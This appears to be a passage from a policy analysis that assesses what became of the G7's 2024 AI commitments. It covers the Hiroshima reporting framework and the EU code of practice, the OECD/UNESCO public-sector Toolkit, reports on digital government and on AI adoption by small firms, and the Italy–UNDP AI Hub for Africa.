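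These objections are reasonable against a league table run by the OECD, but less convincing against comparison in general. Bogen and colleagues note that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps, but that a lack of comparison can also discourage companies from reporting. A developer with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if customers cannot tell its report from a mediocre one. Outside researchers already use public evidence to grade AI developers' transparency and safety policies, without needing the companies' permission.

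Participation since the launch of version 2.0 also weakens the case for flexibility. The new form is more structured than the old one, yet the number of reports in a year rose from 25 to 35. France's recruitment may explain much of the increase, and ticking boxes is very different from being scored. Still, there is no sign that asking for more comparable answers drove away large numbers of organisations.

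Bogen and colleagues propose a middle course that seems better than either a ranking or the status quo. Organisations would state which parts of their reports an independent auditor had examined, and give the auditor's name, the date and the findings. A company with no audit could still take part, but readers would know that its report had not been independently checked. They also suggest that governments and large customers favour companies with meaningful reports when they award contracts. That would give companies a reason to report well, which they mostly lack today.

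The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) from Business at OECD, the body that represents business at the OECD, calls the framework "a monitoring mechanism". In practice, the OECD collects and publishes material that others could use to monitor companies. Outsiders can do some of that monitoring when a developer names its testers and publishes their results, but most other developers disclose too little for this.

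### The hope of a link to EU rules

In March 2024, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, hoped that following the Code might count as conformity with the EU's rules on AI. That would have given companies a legal reason to take the voluntary code seriously. Japan's government funded their work.

The OECD says that taking part in the Reporting Framework "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The EU has its own General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. That code is also voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

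| | Hiroshima Reporting Framework | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Organisations of any size that develop or use AI | Developers of general-purpose models, with a safety chapter for the most capable ones |
| Main reader | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Independent testing | Organisations report whether they use it | Normally expected for the most capable models, with exceptions |
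| Official checks | Eligibility, completeness and working links under the original rules | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| Possible penalty | Removal from the OECD's list | Fines for breaching the AI Act |

The Hiroshima framework is more open than the EU's arrangement. The OECD publishes every report in full, while developers under the EU code send their detailed safety documents to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. On every other row of the table, the EU's arrangement is closer to what most people would call monitoring.

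The EU code and legislation seem to influence the Hiroshima process more than the reverse. Hersey reported that companies emphasised EU legislation when they described how they govern AI, and TELUS Digital sorts its risks by the AI Act's categories. In version 2.0, the OECD lists the EU code among the outside frameworks an organisation may say it follows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate and more detailed document, has headings such as "Systemic risk acceptance determination" that match the EU code's safety chapter. Mistral AI signed the EU code in 2025 but has not yet filed a Hiroshima report.

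## What was promised and delivered on AI in public administration and industry

The ministers' five other promises on AI were easier to keep than the one on monitoring, because four of them called only for a document. All four documents came out by mid-October 2024, well before Italy's presidency ended. The fifth promise, an AI Hub for work with African countries, took until June 2025.

| What the ministers expected | Place in the declaration | Deadline | What followed |
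|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit on AI in the public sector | Paragraphs 50 and 51, Annex 2 | Within Italy's presidency | Published on 15 October 2024 |
| Compendium of digital government services | Paragraph 56, Annex 4 | None | Published on 15 October 2024 |
| Comparison of digital identity systems | Paragraph 57, Annex 4 | None | Published on 15 October 2024 |
| Report on AI adoption by companies, especially MSMEs | Paragraphs 23 and 24 | End of 2024 | Presented on 10 October 2024 |
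| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Paragraph 44 | None | Opened on 20 June 2025 |

The G7 ministers mostly used wording no firmer than they had for monitoring, and again only "look forward to" the first three documents. They promised even less on the Hub, saying only that Italy was "pleased to continue gathering ideas". Everything on the list appeared anyway, probably because the ministers could give the work to an international organisation or an Italian ministry and did not depend on AI companies to volunteer. The declaration also covers non-AI topics, including semiconductors, quantum technology and undersea cables.

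### The Toolkit for public administrations

The OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) is a guide for policymakers and senior officials. Italy sent G7 members 21 questions in April 2024, and the two organisations combined the answers with their own earlier research. Most of the questions were closed, and governments were describing their own work. But they had to attach evidence to most answers, which the Hiroshima questionnaire does not routinely require of companies.

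The Toolkit is closer to a survey of what G7 governments do than to a set of tools. Most of its roughly 80 pages cover national strategies, safeguards, examples and common obstacles. The chapter on running a project is six pages long and divides the work into framing, ideating, prototyping, piloting and scaling up, with monitoring and consultation throughout.

In Annex 2, the ministers asked for help judging where AI is relevant, identifying the skills administrations need, and surveying the policies that may be necessary.

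The survey of policies is the most complete of these. The OECD and UNESCO compare the strategies of all seven countries and the EU. Five of the eight had included the public sector in a broader AI strategy, while Canada and France were still preparing separate strategies for it. Italy had ten principles for AI in public administration, including risk analysis before use and an assessment of how suppliers handle data. The survey also details rules that already applied. The UK had announced in February 2024 that all government departments would have to use its standard for recording how they use algorithms, and US federal agencies had to test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety. The annex specifically mentioned cooperation with private companies, and the Toolkit covers procurement at length.

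On skills, the Toolkit includes OECD and EU frameworks that set out the competencies officials need, and national examples, which personnel departments could use as a starting point. The United States planned a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists, and Italy planned PhD programmes to train more experts.

The Toolkit looks weakest at helping officials judge whether AI is relevant to a task. It classifies governments' reported uses of AI by function and policy area, and describes cases such as Italy's automatic sorting of certified email and American techniques for stopping cheque fraud. This shows where governments have tried AI, but officials also need to know when it is the wrong choice. The OECD and UNESCO warn in their key messages that concerns about privacy or discrimination may outweigh the benefits "in certain areas", but they don't name those areas. A ministry that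 wanted to use AI to assess benefit claims would probably find a process to follow and a list of risks, but would have to decide for itself whether AI was suitable.

The ministers had asked for a "snapshot", and parts of the Toolkit were soon out of date. It lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the American strategy, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, three months after the Toolkit's publication.

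The digital ministers welcomed the Toolkit at their meeting in Cernobbio, where they also discussed the reporting pilot. They were "confident" that the Toolkit would help administrations turn principles into policies, but they did not commit to using it themselves. The OECD and UNESCO published it under their own responsibility, and its contents do not necessarily reflect the official views of their members.

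### Two documents on digital government

The other two documents from Cernobbio have less to do with AI. The OECD's *G7 Compendium of Digital Government Services* (2024) lists nearly 50 services and systems from G7 members and from Ukraine, which the G7 invited to contribute. They include Italy's SPID, a login for public services that about 37.5 million people had, and Ukraine's Diia app, in which citizens can keep 19 official documents. The ministers had asked for examples and a summary of what made them work. The Compendium has both, although the OECD again relied on a short questionnaire to governments.

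The OECD's *G7 Mapping Exercise of Digital Identity Approaches* (2024) examined whether a digital identity from one country could eventually work in another. It compared the definitions, technical standards and "levels of assurance" (how confident a service can be that users are who they claim to be) in the rules of Canada, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU, whose rules cover France, Germany and Italy. The OECD found "significant similarities". The trade publication Biometric Update was less positive, judging by its headline, *G7 digital identity lingo aligned technical standards not so much*. Shared vocabulary helps negotiators, but systems also need compatible standards to accept each other's credentials.

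The ministers arranged follow-up for only one of the three documents, the Mapping Exercise. In Cernobbio, they asked the OECD to circulate it among partners outside the G7 and to report back to the Digital and Tech Working Group.

### The report on AI in companies

Italy held a separate meeting for industry ministers in Rome on 10 October 2024, chaired by Adolfo Urso. The report on companies was ready for the meeting, almost three months before the deadline. Raffaele Spallone, of Urso's ministry, wrote it with Matteo Bandiera, of an Italian centre that helps manufacturers adopt new technology.

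In paragraph 23, the ministers had asked about "companies, especially MSMEs". Spallone and Bandiera (2024), in *G7 Report on Driving Factors and Challenges of AI Adoption and Development*, concentrate on manufacturing, so the report has less to offer a small law firm or a shop. Most of the figures come from earlier surveys, many of them by the OECD:

- 18% of MSMEs had started using generative AI, according to a 2024 survey.
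- 57% of small and medium-sized firms saw more opportunities than risks in it.
- 54% had some kind of programme for digital skills, but only 8% provided internal training and 6% sent employees on external courses.
- Employers named cost as the main barrier to AI, followed by a lack of skills. They mentioned government regulation least often.

In a survey of 200 Italian MSMEs from September 2024, only 19% had adopted AI or were considering it, so actual use must have been lower. Between 41% and 44% said the investment needed to develop their employees' skills was an obstacle.

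Spallone and Bandiera attribute the gap between large and small firms mainly to fixed costs. A large company can spread the cost of an AI system over more sales and can afford to recruit specialists. Spallone and Bandiera note that this explanation fits custom-built systems better than generative AI, which firms can often use for a low monthly fee or for free.

They make five recommendations to companies:

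1. Develop employees' AI skills.
2. Build a culture of learning and sharing knowledge.
3. Modernise existing technology and digitise data before adding AI.
4. Start where the return is likely to be highest.
5. Weigh the cost of building a system against the risk of depending on a supplier.

The six recommendations to governments are to invest in AI, including computing power that small firms can use; support training; encourage partnerships with universities and the private sector; promote cooperation along supply chains; develop risk-based governance; and promote international standards. The advice is sensible but very general. It includes no amounts or dates, so it would be hard to tell later whether a government had followed it.

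In paragraph 24, the ministers also wanted the report to "collect and assess" national policies. Spallone and Bandiera collected many, including Germany's computing centres for science and industry, France's IA Booster programme and the UK's £100 million BridgeAI, but did much less to assess them. They write that France and the UK offset the disadvantage small firms face in getting funding, but they give no results from either programme to support this. They also write that Canada "implemented" its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was still a bill at the time and died in Parliament in January 2025.

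The ministers had also asked that stakeholders be involved. The recommendations drew on questionnaires and discussions arranged with the help of Tech7, a technology industry group. In its statement for the Rome meeting, Tech7 (2024) praised the Italian presidency for gathering the industry's views.

The Rome meeting added little to the report's authority. According to the chair's summary (G7, 2024), the ministers "welcomed" the report, but the summary includes no commitment to carry out the report's recommendations. A chair's summary also carries less weight than a text that all the ministers have negotiated, because it is the host's account of the meeting.

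### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

The Hub, the vaguest item in the declaration, has become the most active. G7 leaders endorsed it at their summit in June 2024. By the Rome meeting in October, Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were designing it around six areas: agriculture, health, infrastructure, education and training, water, and energy. The Hub is part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme of cooperation with Africa. The Plan had 14 partner countries when the Hub opened.

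Italy's industry ministry and UNDP run the Hub from Rome. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) lists a six-month programme that offers start-ups computing credits and mentoring, a second programme to build AI infrastructure in Africa, and 25 partnerships with companies, governments and other bodies.

A year later, 130 African start-ups had used processors on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). One of them, Crane AI Labs, ran a language model on Leonardo to process Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda. This is the best evidence that any of the five items changed what people do, because start-ups got access to scarce and expensive computing power. However, UNDP is one of the Hub's operators, and it does not say in the announcement how much computing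 time each start-up received or what they would have done without it.

The partnerships are harder to judge because some are less definite than others. In June 2026, the Hub announced seven more at an event in Bologna. In one, an agricultural institute will test crop disease models from a company called DeepLeaf. In another, a company has only "expressed interest" in providing refurbished phones and laptops.

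The Hub has since taken on bigger projects with the African Development Bank. In September 2026, the two joined Google and Apolitical, which trains public servants, to launch a free AI course for African officials (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training*, 2026). They are also working on the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which is meant to mobilise $1 billion a year for a decade. UNDP (2026) projects that the initiative can contribute to 25 million jobs. In October 2026, the partners were still moving "from launch to delivery", with plans to begin in five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

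### What later presidencies did

Canada took up both subjects in 2025. At the Kananaskis summit, G7 leaders committed to increasing the use of AI in the public sector and helping smaller firms adopt it, and promised a road map for companies, the trade publication Fibre2Fashion reported. Much of the work that followed was research on small firms. An OECD discussion paper sorts them into "AI Novices", "Explorers", "Optimisers" and "Champions" so that governments can match support to each firm's readiness (summarised in Think Digital's *AI adoption by small and medium sized enterprises*). The Quebec institute Mila (2025) published case studies that drew on the experience of Canada's three national AI institutes.

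*The SME AI adoption blueprint*, the Canadian presidency's guide for small firms, was published by Canada's industry department, ISED, in December 2025. It cites newer research showing that AI adoption rose from 9.9% in 2023 to 20.5% in 2025 in the UK, and from 4.9% to 9.25% in the United States. Adoption still varied by company size. In Germany, 28.2% of medium-sized companies used AI, compared with 16.9% of small ones.

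The G7 does not deserve credit for this growth. British adoption had already reached 16.1% in 2024, and the Italian report came out only that October. Small firms had more direct reasons to try AI, such as cheap generative tools. Few small-business owners are likely to read a G7 report, so any influence would have to come through governments and business associations that acted on it.

France's 2026 presidency gave smaller firms some attention through version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework, but this is part of the work on the Code of Conduct and has little to do with the barriers of cost and skills that Spallone and Bandiera described. The Hub continued in 2026 under Italy and UNDP, so it does not need each new presidency to adopt it.

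The OECD has continued the research on AI in public administration. In September 2025 it published a report on AI in 11 core government functions, including tax administration, according to RegFollower. In its 2026 outlook on digital government, the OECD says that governments have laid the foundations and now need to produce measurable benefits (Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*).

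None of this shows that a government used the Toolkit. Many of the policies in it were already in force or in preparation when the OECD and UNESCO collected them, so they are not evidence of its influence. Better evidence would be a ministry that cited the Toolkit in its own rules, or changed a project after working through the stages. An OECD report on Chile lists the Mapping Exercise among its references, but the OECD was citing its own work. The ministers did not ask anyone to track whether administrations used the Toolkit or the Compendium, or whether firms followed the advice in the MSME report.
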